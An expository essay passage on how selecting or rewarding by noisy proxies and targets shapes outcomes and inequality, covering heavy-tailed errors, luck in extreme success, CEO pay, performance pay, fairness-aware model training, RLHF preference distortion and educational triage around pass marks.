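Both selection theorems assume that error is independent of the target, and their conclusions can fail under weaker assumptions. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact for everyone except people with V between −1 and 1, whose scores have light-tailed, normal errors with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. Nearly all the extreme scores go to people in this middle band, because the ablest people have no errors to raise their scores. The mean V of the top scorers therefore stops growing as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, state that it falls to 0, but the correct limit appears to be 1, because people at the top of the band need slightly smaller errors than others in the band to reach the same score.

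If large errors are most common among the worst candidates, selecting on the proxy can do worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of V, but its tail is thicker where V is lower. As the cut-off rises, the mean V of the selected candidates falls towards minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that their benign case still holds when V and the error are dependent normal variables, as long as V varies more than the error. In their strong case, V is exponential with a mean of 1, and people with low V get the largest errors. The winners' mean V at a high cut-off m is then about (η/m)^a, where η is the smallest possible error and a is the tail exponent of the errors. A lighter tail has a larger a, so they conclude that the winners' mean V falls faster as m rises when the errors have lighter tails.

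That is true at a fixed cut-off. But the share of people who score above m is also about (η/m)^a, so the winners' mean V roughly equals the share selected, whatever the exponent. In this example, an institution with a fixed number of places therefore gets people with almost the same mean V however heavy the tail is. If it takes the top 1%, their mean V is about 0.01, compared with 1 in the population.

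### Rewards without limit

Suppose the institution pays each winner in proportion to score. In the example with independent Pareto errors, the average winner above a cut-off of 100 receives ten times as much as the average winner above a cut-off of 10, but is closer to the population average in ability. The variance of payments among the winners is also infinite.

With normal errors, stricter selection reduces the variance of the winners' ability towards 1 − r. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the variance falls at first but then returns to that of the whole population, because a very strict cut-off picks people almost regardless of ability. An economy that pays by such a score can therefore have an ever-larger pay gap between the top and everyone else, while the people at the top are no abler than average and vary in ability as much as the whole population does.

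This can happen only if the score has no practical ceiling. The error on a test marked out of 100 cannot exceed 100 points, but luck can multiply an investor's fortune or a novelist's sales many times over.

### Extreme success as a sign of luck

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, get a similar result when success makes further success more likely. SBY News' *we should follow those who finish* (2012) describes their simulation of a game with many rounds. The most skilled players ended up in a second tier of reliable performers. Those in the first tier had often been lucky early on or had taken big risks that happened to succeed.

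According to *A normative theory of luck*, this happens because exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances. Suppose one person in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance of success in each of ten rounds, while everyone else has a 50% chance. For half of the people, the rounds are independent. For the other half, the first result repeats in every later round, as may happen when strong early sales lead shops to display a book prominently. Skilled people then make up 75% of those with nine successes but only 17% of those with ten, because almost everyone with ten successes comes from the half whose first result repeats.

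Failure is an equally ambiguous sign of skill. About 4% of people with no successes are skilled, compared with almost none of those with exactly one.

No single error in this example is large. The top result is uninformative because the person who got it was probably in an unreliable setting. For the same reason, overseas applicants, whose test scores were noisier, got more than their share of places under a cut-off based on raw scores.

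*A normative theory of luck* contrasts Denrell and Liu's model with two earlier ones associated with the organisation theorist James March. In the 1977 model, competition has already removed the unskilled, so differences among the survivors are mostly due to luck. In the 1991 model, winning against many rivals requires taking excessive risk. Expected merit probably levels off near the top in both of these models, whereas in Denrell and Liu's it can fall.

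*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that correctly predicting a huge hit can be a sign of poor judgement, possibly because people who make extreme forecasts are the most likely to be right about extreme events. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of the survivors of selection can first rise and then fall, even when performance is just skill plus noise and skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

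These models show that the best results can come from people who are not the most skilled. They don't establish how often this happens in real careers, which depends on how much the role of luck varies between settings.

### Small differences in large markets

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed a rival explanation for enormous rewards, his theory of superstars, which does not depend on luck. Listeners do not regard two mediocre concerts as a substitute for one excellent concert, and a recording costs little more to make for a million people than for a thousand. A singer whom most listeners slightly prefer can therefore serve almost the whole market. Earnings rise much faster than talent and become more concentrated as the market grows.

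Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) uses this idea to model chief executives' pay. A chief executive's talent raises a firm's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more money in a larger firm. Competition therefore matches the most talented executive with the largest firm, the second most talented with the second largest, and so on.

The extra pay of each executive over the next one down equals the extra value they add to the firm. Calculating this requires firm sizes and talent gaps. Firm size is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the firm's rank. For talent, Gabaix and Landier use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima. It implies that for nearly all standard distributions, the talent gap between neighbours near the top is roughly proportional to n^(β−1), where β depends on the tail of the distribution.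 Multiplying firm size by the talent gap shows how the pay gap varies with rank, and adding up the pay gaps makes pay proportional to n^(−(1−β)).

Studies typically find that pay rises with the cube root of firm size, which implies a β of about 2/3. The top executive should then earn about 6.3 times (250^(1/3)) as much as the one ranked 250th, in line with the paper's figure of over 500% more. Yet replacing the 250th executive with the top one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, or $80 million at a firm worth $500 billion.

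A β above zero also means that talent has an upper limit. Pay can still grow without limit because the size of the largest firms can. The heavy tail here is in the scale of the job, whereas in Theorem 5 it is in the error.

Within a single year, a firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive about twice as much. But if every firm becomes six times as large, they all bid more for the same executives, and pay rises sixfold at every firm. In the model, the sixfold rise in the market value of large firms between 1980 and 2003 therefore explains the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay. In this calculation, relative inequality among chief executives does not change, but the gap between them and workers whose pay has not grown with firm size becomes much wider.

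### Telling the two accounts apart

The shape of a distribution does not reveal what caused its extreme outcomes. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the group's total market value. This concentration could come from heavy-tailed luck, self-reinforcing success or small differences in quality multiplied by large markets. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* makes the same point about science, sport and the arts, where output is also strongly skewed.

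Changes in firm size are more informative. If the market multiplies small differences, an executive's pay should rise with both the size of their own firm and the size of firms in general. In American data for 1992 to 2004, Gabaix and Landier find that pay is about 0.37% higher at a firm that is 1% larger, and rises by about 0.72% when the value of the 250th-largest firm rises by 1%. The model predicts increases of a third and two-thirds of a percent.

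A later test used years outside the original study. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, report that firm value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 while chief executives' pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved in the predicted direction both times, but only roughly in proportion to firm value. By 2011, firm value was within about 1% of its 2007 level, while pay was still 12% below.

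Market scale explains chief executives' pay less well before 1970. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007) suggests that social conventions, and perhaps the threat of legal action, kept their pay far below what they contributed in that period. If so, market scale explains pay only when norms don't hold it down.

A third account is that executives use their power over boards to overpay themselves. Naked Capitalism's *New Study Debunks Myth That Exorbitant CEO Pay Results from "Talent"* (2015) quotes a study that found chief executives earning 5.84 times as much as the top 0.1% of wage earners in 2013, up from 3.18 times between 1947 and 1979. The study treats this as evidence against a competitive market for talent. The evidence is weak, because Rosen's theory also predicts that pay will rise faster for people who run growing companies than for surgeons and lawyers whose work has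 not grown in scale. Gabaix and Landier reply to the overpayment theory that, taken literally, it would mean the average chief executive "steals" about 80% of his pay. Their reply assumes that pay in 1980 was about right, which is doubtful if norms had been holding it down. They also accept that if a few badly governed firms overpay, competition can spread the increase to all the others.

None of this evidence measures talent directly. The 0.016% figure is an inference from pay and firm size that assumes the model is correct, and no realistic study could check it. If a large firm's value typically moves by 20% in a year for other reasons, a study would need about 1.6 million firm-years of data to reduce the standard error of an average to 0.016%.

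A footnote in Gabaix and Landier's paper brings the two accounts closer together by defining talent as expected talent, given an executive's track record and characteristics. Boards in the model therefore pay for an estimate of V, which may depend partly on past luck, and the largest firms compete for the executives with the highest estimates. Actual talent may vary more than these estimates, so the true differences between executives may exceed 0.016%. But if track records have heavy-tailed errors, a board that understood Theorem 5 would pay little extra for the best record, and large premiums for extreme success would suggest that boards were mistaking luck for skill.

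A second, independent performance would separate luck from talent most clearly. In the Pareto example, people who score above 10 average about 20 the first time and about 2.2 the second, close to the population average of 2. If talent had the heavy tail and errors were small, their second scores would be almost as high as their first. The earlier success must not be able to help the second performance, as when a famous novelist publishes under an unknown name. A second bestseller under the famous name would be weak evidence, because the first one helps to sell it.

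## Targets that reward the average

An institution can raise its score by selecting who is in the group or by helping the people it already has. If its time is limited, it has to decide whom to help, and the score rises fastest when effort goes where it adds most to the score. This can affect the spread even if the institution records everyone's output perfectly, because the formula that turns those outputs into a target determines who gets help.

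### Three workers and one unit of effort

Suppose three workers produce 1, 2 and 3 units a day. Their manager has one unit of effort to divide among them, and a worker who receives m of it produces 1 + m times as much as before. Giving one worker the whole unit of effort doubles that worker's output.

A manager who wants the highest average output can add 1 unit by helping her weakest worker, 2 by helping the middle one or 3 by helping the best. She puts all her effort into the best worker, and the three workers' outputs go from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 6.

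Suppose she maximises the sum of the logarithms of output. The logarithm of a(1 + m) is log a + log(1 + m), so a worker's starting output, a, doesn't affect how much her help adds to the sum. A little more help raises the sum in proportion to 1/(1 + m), which is largest for the worker who has had the least help. She therefore gives each worker a third of a unit, and each worker's output grows by a third.

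If she maximises the lowest output, the whole unit goes to the weakest worker and the outputs become 2, 2 and 3.

| Target | Outputs | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Highest average | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 0.72 |
| Highest sum of logarithms | 1.33, 2.67, 4 | 2.67 | 0.41 |
| Highest minimum | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 0.20 |

All three targets belong to a family that economists use to set how much weight low outcomes get. The manager adds up y^(1−ε)/(1 − ε) over the workers, where y is a worker's final output. Setting ε to 0 gives the plain sum, the limit at ε = 1 gives logarithms, and a very large ε approaches the minimum. When every worker gets some help, final outputs are proportional to a^(1/ε). With ε = 2, the outputs are 1.75, 2.48 and 3.03, so the best worker produces 1.7 times as much as the weakest, compared with three times under logarithms.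 The ratios between workers are wider than under logarithms when ε is below 1 and narrower when it is above 1.

In Neth's teacher example, the second pupil got nothing because the proxy left that pupil out. Here the two weaker workers get nothing even though the average counts everyone equally.

The result also depends on how effort works. Suppose a unit of effort instead closes half the distance between a worker's output and a ceiling of 4. It adds 1.5 to the weakest worker's output, 1 to the middle worker's and 0.5 to the best worker's. A manager who maximises the average now helps the weakest worker, so the outputs become 2.5, 2 and 3, and the coefficient of variation falls to 0.16. Pursuing the average widens the spread when help multiplies existing ability and narrows it when help makes up for what people lack. Evidence is needed to determine which case applies in a real workplace, whether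 the help is a manager's attention or AI assistance.

### Bonuses for managers on a fruit farm

*Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2006) reports an experiment on a British fruit farm. The pickers were students from Eastern Europe who lived on the farm and earned a piece rate, a fixed sum per kilogram of fruit. Each field manager assigned rows of plants to about 20 pickers and replaced their full crates with empty ones. A picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses about 8% of her output. That is more fruit for a fast picker than for a slow one, so prompt help from a manager adds more to the fast picker's output.

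The economists' model closely resembles the three-worker example. A picker's output is (1 + km)e, where e is her own effort, m is the manager's attention and k is how much that attention matters. Attention also makes her effort pay better, so she works harder. Full attention therefore multiplies her output by (1 + k)² rather than 1 + k.

From 1 May to 26 June 2003, the ten field managers and the general manager earned fixed wages. From 27 June to the end of August, they could also earn a daily bonus that rose with the average productivity of the pickers on a field once that average passed a threshold. The pickers stayed on piece rates throughout. The managers did not know they were part of an experiment.

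Average productivity rose by 21%, and the coefficient of variation of the pickers' productivity rose by 38%. These estimates control for differences between fields and managers, the pickers' experience and the gradual depletion of each field.

Although all the managers switched on the same day, the change probably wasn't caused by something else that happened in late June. In 2004 the managers earned fixed wages all season, and in the second half average productivity stayed level while the spread fell. The 2003 productivity gain also depended on how likely managers were to earn the bonus. The gain was close to 60% in newly opened fields, where the threshold was easiest to reach, and vanished in nearly exhausted ones.

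The increase in spread did not vary with the age of the field in this way, which is harder to reconcile with the incentive. Bandiera and colleagues suggest that rows normally become more alike as a field empties, and that managers offset this by continuing to favour the best pickers.

Among pickers who worked in both periods, productivity rose by more than a third at the 90th percentile, with no statistically reliable change at the median or below. Nobody recorded which rows the managers gave to whom, so favouritism is an inference from this pattern. The piece rate may also have contributed. The farm set it so that an average picker would earn a target hourly wage, and it fell by 23% as average productivity rose. Slow pickers then earned less per kilogram because others had become faster, so they had less reason to hurry.

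### Why firing the slowest pickers did not narrow the spread

The general manager decided who would pick each day. After the bonus began, he never again chose 67 of the 197 pickers, whereas in 2004 he dropped nobody. To separate the effect of this selection from that of the managers' favouritism, the economists calculated that average productivity would have risen by 7.5% to 11.1% if he had kept choosing each picker as often as before, compared with a raw increase of 25%. Selection therefore accounted for at least half of the gain in the average, but favouritism accounted for nearly all of the increase in spread.

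A strict cut-off usually makes the remaining workers more alike. If productivity is normally distributed and a manager removes the slowest third, the variance among the rest falls by more than half. The pickers' productivity explains why the farm was different.

| Group | Kilograms an hour under fixed wages | Kilograms an hour under the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the remaining 130 who picked most often | 9.03 | 11.11 |
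| Other remaining pickers | 7.45 | 7.35 |
| The 67 who never picked again | 6.79 | – |

The pickers who lost their places had been only slightly slower, on average, than most of those who stayed. The standard deviation within each of these two groups was about 2 kilograms an hour, so many of the rejected pickers had been faster than many who remained. The general manager had removed a third of the workforce without making it more uniform. Under fixed wages, the standard deviation between pickers was 2.43 among all 197 and 2.49 among the 130 who stayed.

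The same thing happens in the model, which measures spread by the gap between two pickers chosen from three. If the three have the fixed-wage productivities in the table, dropping the slowest raises the average gap from 1.49 to 1.58. If their outputs are 1, 2 and 3, dropping the slowest lowers it from 1.33 to 1. Firing narrows the spread in this model only if the slowest picker is far enough behind the other two.

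Under the bonus, the gap between the most frequent pickers and the other remaining pickers more than doubled, from 1.58 to 3.76 kilograms an hour. The share of days on which the rejected pickers had no work rose from 19% to 34%, while for the most frequent pickers it rose only from 4% to 6%.

The result may not apply to teams. Each picker worked alone, so a manager could help one without helping the others. When helping one worker also helps their colleagues, favouring the best worker has less of an advantage.

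### Paying workers for their own output

A firm can also reward workers directly, so that each decides how hard to work. In a simple model, a worker with ability A earns b for each unit and would need e²/(2A) to compensate her for the effort of producing e units. She keeps working until the compensation she would need for one more unit, e/A, equals the piece rate, b. She therefore produces bA units and earns b²A. Doubling the piece rate doubles everyone's output without changing its coefficient of variation, which equals that of ability.

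Under an hourly wage with a minimum standard, nobody gains by exceeding it, so in theory everyone produces the same amount. Switching to a piece rate lets differences in ability appear in output.

Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite Glass, an American company that installs car windscreens. During 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate that averaged about $20 a window, with guaranteed pay of about $11 an hour. Output per worker rose by 36%, after allowing for the month and year. The same worker installed about 20% more, and most of the remaining gain came from changes in who worked there. Lazear (2000), the published version, gives a total gain of 44%. Most of the difference may arise because the 36% is a change of 0.36 in the logarithm of output, which corresponds to an increase of 43%.

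Lazear predicted that the variance of output would rise, and it rose by about 26%. But average output rose too, and the spread fell slightly relative to that average.

| | Hourly wages | Piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean windows installed per day | 2.69 | 3.23 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mean monthly pay | $2,226 | $2,279 |
| Standard deviation | $800 | $951 |
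| Coefficient of variation | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Pay became more unequal on both measures, because it now followed output more closely. These raw figures mix differences between workers with differences between months and places, and Safelite introduced the scheme first in areas where wages were lower. In them, output also varied a great deal under hourly wages, contrary to the simple theory.

Sorting worked differently here than on the farm. The guarantee gave the least able installers a reason to stay, while the piece rate gave the most able a new reason to join or stay. In Lazear's model, the range of ability therefore extends upwards without losing the least able. The turnover records partly support this. The scheme raised turnover overall, but made the most productive installers less likely to leave relative to the others.

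*Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) describes how better measurement can spread out pay even if nobody's output changes. A firm that does not measure individual output has to pay everyone according to the average. A firm that does can pay each worker according to their own output, minus the cost of measuring it.

Suppose three workers produce 1, 2 and 3, and all earn a salary of 2. A rival firm can measure output at a cost of 0.2 per worker, so it offers the best worker 2.8, and she leaves. The first firm can now afford an average salary of only 1.5, so the middle worker also leaves, for 1.8, and the weakest worker's salary falls to 1. The coefficient of variation of pay has risen from zero to 0.39. If measurement cost more than 1 per worker, nobody would have moved.

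Promotions can further separate pay from output. Lazear and Shaw give the example of Jeffrey Immelt, who earned $1 million as a vice-president of General Electric and $2.75 million in base pay in his first year as its chief executive. His skills cannot have improved that much in so short a time. In tournament theory, which Lazear and Sherwin Rosen developed, such a salary is a prize that motivates lower-ranked employees. A larger prize motivates more effort but also gives rivals more reason to sabotage one another, which limits how large a pay gap a firm will want.

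### Performance pay and American wages

Wage inequality in the United States grew mainly in the upper half of the distribution. Lazear and Shaw report that a worker at the 90th percentile earned about 1.9 times the median hourly wage in 1974 and about 2.3 times three decades later. Over the same period, the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile rose from about 1.9 to about 2.0. Meanwhile, the share of large firms with more than a fifth of their workforce on individual incentives rose from 38% to 67%.

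Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2009) estimate that performance pay accounts for 21% of the growth in the variance of men's wages between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and for most of the growth in inequality above the 80th percentile. Their working paper, *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality* (2007), had put the first figure at 24%. They find that wages follow workers' skills more closely in jobs with performance pay than in other jobs, and that the reward for skill grew faster in jobs with performance pay.

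In the account of Lemieux and colleagues, performance pay is a channel through which other changes, such as new technology, affect inequality. These changes make skill more valuable, which leads more firms to adopt performance pay and to reward skill more steeply. Without bonuses, employers competing for skilled people might have raised salaries instead, so the 21% is not an estimate of how much inequality a ban on bonuses would have prevented.

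Self-selection complicates the estimate further. Residual wage inequality is the part of wage inequality that workers' measured characteristics do not explain, and Tang, Tang and Wang attribute about 80% of its growth to differences within jobs (*Within-Job Wage Inequality*). In their model, performance pay amplifies these differences because abler workers choose the positions that offer it. Part of the wage gap between positions with and without performance pay would then exist under any pay scheme.

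The effect of performance pay on inequality also depends on the period and the measure of income. Employer survey data suggest that performance pay contributed only modestly to rising inequality between 1994 and 2010. Hourly wages are more unequal under performance pay, but American household data show a smaller variance of annual earnings than under fixed wages. One possible reason is that fixed wages lead to more involuntary unemployment, which makes hours of work more unequal. On the fruit farm, by contrast, the weakest pickers became slower and got fewer days of work, but there the bonus went to their managers.

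There is strong evidence that performance pay ties wages more closely to output, but it is much less certain how much of the national rise in inequality is due to performance pay.

### Average error in model training

Developers usually train a machine-learning model to minimise its average error over a set of examples. If one group of users supplies 90% of the examples and another supplies 10%, reducing the first group's error by one point lowers the average nine times as much as the same reduction for the second. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data may serve both groups well, but a conflict arises when a change that helps one group harms the other.

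In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto and colleagues examine what happens when badly served users leave. Their group then makes up a smaller share of the data, so the next version of the model gives it even less weight.

Suppose an app has 600 users in group A and 400 in group B. A single setting, θ, determines its error rates, which are θ² for group A and (1 − θ)² for group B. The average error is lowest at θ = 0.4, where the error rate is 16% for A, 36% for B and 24% overall. In each round, users leave in proportion to their group's error rate, 100 new users join each group, and the developer retrains the app.

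After five rounds, group A has about 747 users and group B has 208. The error rate has fallen to 5% for A and risen to 61% for B. The average error among current users has still fallen from 24% to 17%, partly because many of the people the app served badly have left.

The developer could instead minimise the error of the worst-served group by setting θ to 0.5, which gives both groups an error rate of 25%. At the start, this raises the average error by only one percentage point. Group B stays at 400 users, while group A shrinks towards 400. After five rounds the app has about 848 users, compared with 955 under average-error training, so a company that cared only about the size of its audience would still minimise average error.

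### Training for the worst-served group

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) describes a simple way to do this. The algorithm finds the group with the highest error on a comparison sample, draws a new example from that group, adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error on it, and repeats. Like the manager who maximises the lowest output, it always works next on whoever is furthest behind. The model's performance on new data depends on the size of the smallest group's sample, so groups with few examples remain hard to protect.

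Minimising the largest group error is different from making group errors equal. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 10% for one group and 20% for another, and one model achieves both. Equalising the errors would raise the first group's error to 20% without helping the second. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) states the general result that minimising the largest group error leaves no group with a higher error than equalising errors would.

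The minimax rule can also leave much undecided. Suppose that in the three-worker example no amount of help could raise the weakest worker's output. The minimum would be 1 whatever the manager did, so a manager who cared only about the minimum would accept outputs of 1, 2 and 6. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends the rule by first making the worst group's error as low as possible, then the second-worst group's, and so on. Under this extended rule, the manager would divide her effort between the other two workers until the outputs were 1, 3.6 and 3.6.

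Both rules require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and his co-authors consider the case where the developer lacks this information and so cannot measure the worst group's error directly. The developer can instead give more weight to any example with a high error, but some of those examples will be mislabelled or impossible to predict, and the model may then lose accuracy without any benefit. Protecting the worst group also guarantees nothing to a badly served person in a group that does well on average.

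### Whose preferences an average serves

Language models raise a related problem because their users may disagree about which answer is best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. The developers then fit one reward model to all the choices and train the language model to produce answers that score highly on it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say this trains the model for a "mythical user", and ask whether it serves real users well even on average.

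They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, a number they call the user's utility. A user prefers answer X to answer Y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y)))),

where u is the user's utility. The higher β is, the more consistently people choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations.

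Suppose 60% of users value X at 0.3 and Y at 0, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Average utility is 0.18 for X and 0.40 for Y. If β is 10, members of the majority choose X about 95% of the time and members of the minority almost always choose Y. X therefore wins 57% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks it higher. Users get less than half the average utility that Y would have given them.

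If β is 1, X wins only 45% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly prefers Y. People with a mild preference often choose against it, while people with a strong preference do so less often. How often people choose against their preference therefore indicates how much they care, and this information is lost when everyone chooses consistently.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2. With β = 10, no method can guarantee every population more than about a fifth of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, reaches this limit. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, even when training can change the model freely. When developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they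 normally do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much real users lose. Nash learning, the better method, doesn't solve every problem either. With free choice between X and Y and β at 10, it would also choose X, because X wins the vote. Gölz and his co-authors note that their results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a single set of scores to votes from users with different tastes and tasks.

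Even a method with no distortion would maximise only the average. The next table compares four ways of answering the users in the example.

| Answers given | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Always Y | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| X 77% of the time, otherwise Y | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| X to the majority, Y to the minority | 0.30 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

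Switching from X to Y corrects the reward model's mistake and more than doubles the average utility, but it also makes utility more unequal. The mixture in the third row maximises the lowest utility and has a higher average than always giving X. A guarantee about the population's average does not distinguish a model that serves everyone moderately well from one that serves some people very well and others not at all. A separate guarantee for each group could make this distinction. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies such guarantees.

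All these comparisons assume that one person's 0.3 means the same as another's, which votes between pairs of answers cannot establish. Personalised answers depend less on that assumption because both groups get the answer they prefer, as in the last row, and neither gives anything up for the other. However, the developer must first find out which group each user belongs to.

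## Targets with a pass mark or a floor

Many institutions count the people who meet a threshold rather than measuring the average. They count, for example, pupils who pass a test or patients whose blood pressure is below a limit. Nobody who already meets the threshold has to improve, which seems to favour the weak, but whether the weakest people benefit depends largely on how far they are from meeting it.

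### Pupils near the pass mark

Suppose five pupils have expected scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test. Each pupil's actual score is normally distributed around the expected score, with a standard deviation of 5. Their teacher has enough spare time to raise one pupil's expected score by 5 points, and the school judges her by the number of pupils who reach 55.

Her help would raise the middle pupil's chance of passing from 16% to 50%. It would raise the chance from 84% to 98% for the pupil at 60, and from 0.1% to 2% for the pupil at 40. It would make almost no difference to the other two. Because effort goes where it adds most to the target, she helps the middle pupil, and she would help a different pupil if the pass mark moved.

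| Pass mark | Pupil who gets the help | Standard deviation of expected scores | Weakest pupil's distance below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help given | – | 14.1 | 20 |
| 35 | The one at 30 | 12.8 | 16 |
| 45 | The one at 40 | 13.6 | 21 |
| 55 | The one at 50 | 14.3 | 21 |
| 65 | The one at 60 | 15.0 | 21 |
| 75 | The one at 70 | 15.6 | 21 |

A low pass mark narrows the spread of outcomes, while a high one widens it. With a pass mark of 45, the standard deviation falls even though the weakest pupil ends up further behind the rest of the class.

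If A is a pupil's expected score before the help and G is the gain, then

Var(A + G) = Var(A) + 2Cov(A, G) + Var(G).

The variance falls only if weaker pupils gain so much more than stronger ones that the negative covariance term outweighs Var(G). If the three middle pupils each gain 5 points, the covariance is zero and the standard deviation rises only from 14.1 to 14.4. But the gap between the weakest pupil and the middle one grows from 20 points to 25, and the strongest pupil's lead over the middle one shrinks to 15.

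Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, analyse a school that can choose how much extra help, e, to give each pupil. A pupil of ability α scores α + e plus a random error, the pass mark is T, and each unit of help costs c. The school also bears a penalty that rises with the number of failures. It helps a pupil until

(penalty for one more failure) × f(T − α − e) = c,

where f is the height of the error's bell curve at the pupil's remaining distance from the mark. This condition has the same solution for every pupil who gets help, so they all end up with the same expected score, slightly above the mark.

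Suppose the errors again have a standard deviation of 5, and one point of help costs 5% of the penalty for a failure. The school then brings everyone it helps to about 5 points above the mark. A pupil who starts 11 points below the mark gets almost 16 points of help, while one who starts 12 points below gets none, because helping them would cost more than the expected benefit. Differences vanish among the pupils who get help, and a wide gap opens between them and the pupils who started just below them.

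Raising the pass mark can increase the help that the strongest pupils get, but cannot reduce it. It may put passing out of reach for the weakest, although Neal and Schanzenbach note an opposing effect. More pupils fail under a higher mark, and if penalties escalate with the number of failures, preventing each failure becomes more valuable.

### Two reforms in Chicago

Neal and Schanzenbach tested these predictions on two reforms in Chicago's public schools. In 1996 the district began placing elementary schools on probation, mainly according to how many pupils reached the national norm in reading. In 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act made an existing Illinois test the basis for sanctions. Schools had to get a set share of pupils to a "proficient" score, and that share had to rise to 100% by 2014.

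For the 2002 reform, they compared fifth-graders (about eleven years old) tested that spring with those tested a year earlier. Both cohorts had taken the state test in third grade, when it carried few consequences. The economists divided pupils into tenths by their third-grade results and used the earlier cohort to predict the later cohort's fifth-grade scores within each tenth. They took the difference between actual and predicted scores as the estimated effect of the reform.

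Pupils in the third to ninth tenths did better than predicted in both reading and mathematics. The gains were largest in the sixth tenth, at just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in mathematics. Pupils in the bottom two tenths, who had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard before the reform, did not gain. The lowest tenth scored about 0.04 standard deviations below prediction in mathematics. Evidence for the top tenth was mixed.

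The fifth-grade results after the 1996 reform look similar. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils tested in 1998 with pupils tested in 1996 on the same form of the test. Scores in the middle rose by about a month's worth of learning, while scores at the top and bottom stayed level or fell.

Sixth-graders who missed another, much lower mark had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. Even pupils in the lowest tenth had almost a 20% chance of reaching this mark in either subject. Sixth-graders gained more than fifth-graders at every level, and those in the third and fourth tenths gained more than two months of learning. There was some evidence of gains in the lowest tenth, but the estimates for the weakest 5% were close to zero. This fits the prediction that a lower mark extends the gains to weaker pupils, but the threat of summer school also gave the pupils themselves a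 reason to work.

Other changes between the cohorts could have affected the scores. To check, Neal and Schanzenbach compared the fifth-graders of 2004 with those of 2005, when both cohorts were subject to the federal law, and did not find the same pattern. They had no direct measure of teachers' effort, so the pattern might instead have arisen because schools chose lessons that suited pupils in the middle. But case studies support their explanation. In one Texas school, teachers sorted pupils by their chances of passing and concentrated on those close to the pass mark. Researchers call this practice educational triage, after the sorting of casualties in an emergency.

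The reform may have widened gaps within Chicago while narrowing the gap between Chicago and the rest of Illinois. About half of the country's fifth-graders would have met the state's standards, but a pupil near the middle in Chicago had only about a one in five chance of meeting them in mathematics and one in three in reading. Raising the scores of Chicago's middle pupils therefore helped pupils who were behind by state standards. Neal and Schanzenbach accept that the law may have narrowed the gap between white and minority pupils statewide, but estimate that it left behind more than 25,000 pupils in Chicago at any one time.

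### Easier and harder standards

When the same schools face an easy standard in one subject and a hard one in another, comparing the subjects can show how the difficulty of the pass mark affects results. Jennifer Jennings and Heeju Sohn made this comparison in *Measure for Measure* (2014), a study of a large urban school district. The Society Pages' *Testing in the Trenches* (2014) identifies the district as Houston and the period as 2001 to 2004. Reading had the easier standard, and more pupils passed it than passed mathematics. On the tests that counted for the schools, weaker pupils narrowed the gap with stronger pupils in reading but fell further behind in mathematics.

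Houston's pupils also took tests of similar skills that had no consequences for their schools. On those tests, Jennings and Sohn found no effect on inequality in reading or mathematics. They conclude that teachers had drilled pupils near the mark in skills specific to the official test. If so, the narrower spread of official scores in reading and the wider spread in mathematics mainly reflect changes in the spread of E, and the reform had little visible effect on the spread of V.

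North Carolina raised its pass mark in mathematics in 2006 and in reading in 2008. Lauen and Gaddis (2016) report in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* that the gap between low achievers and pupils near grade level then grew. In Texas in the 1990s, schools at risk of the lowest official rating concentrated on their weaker pupils. David Deming and colleagues report that this affected those pupils' long-run outcomes as well as their scores.

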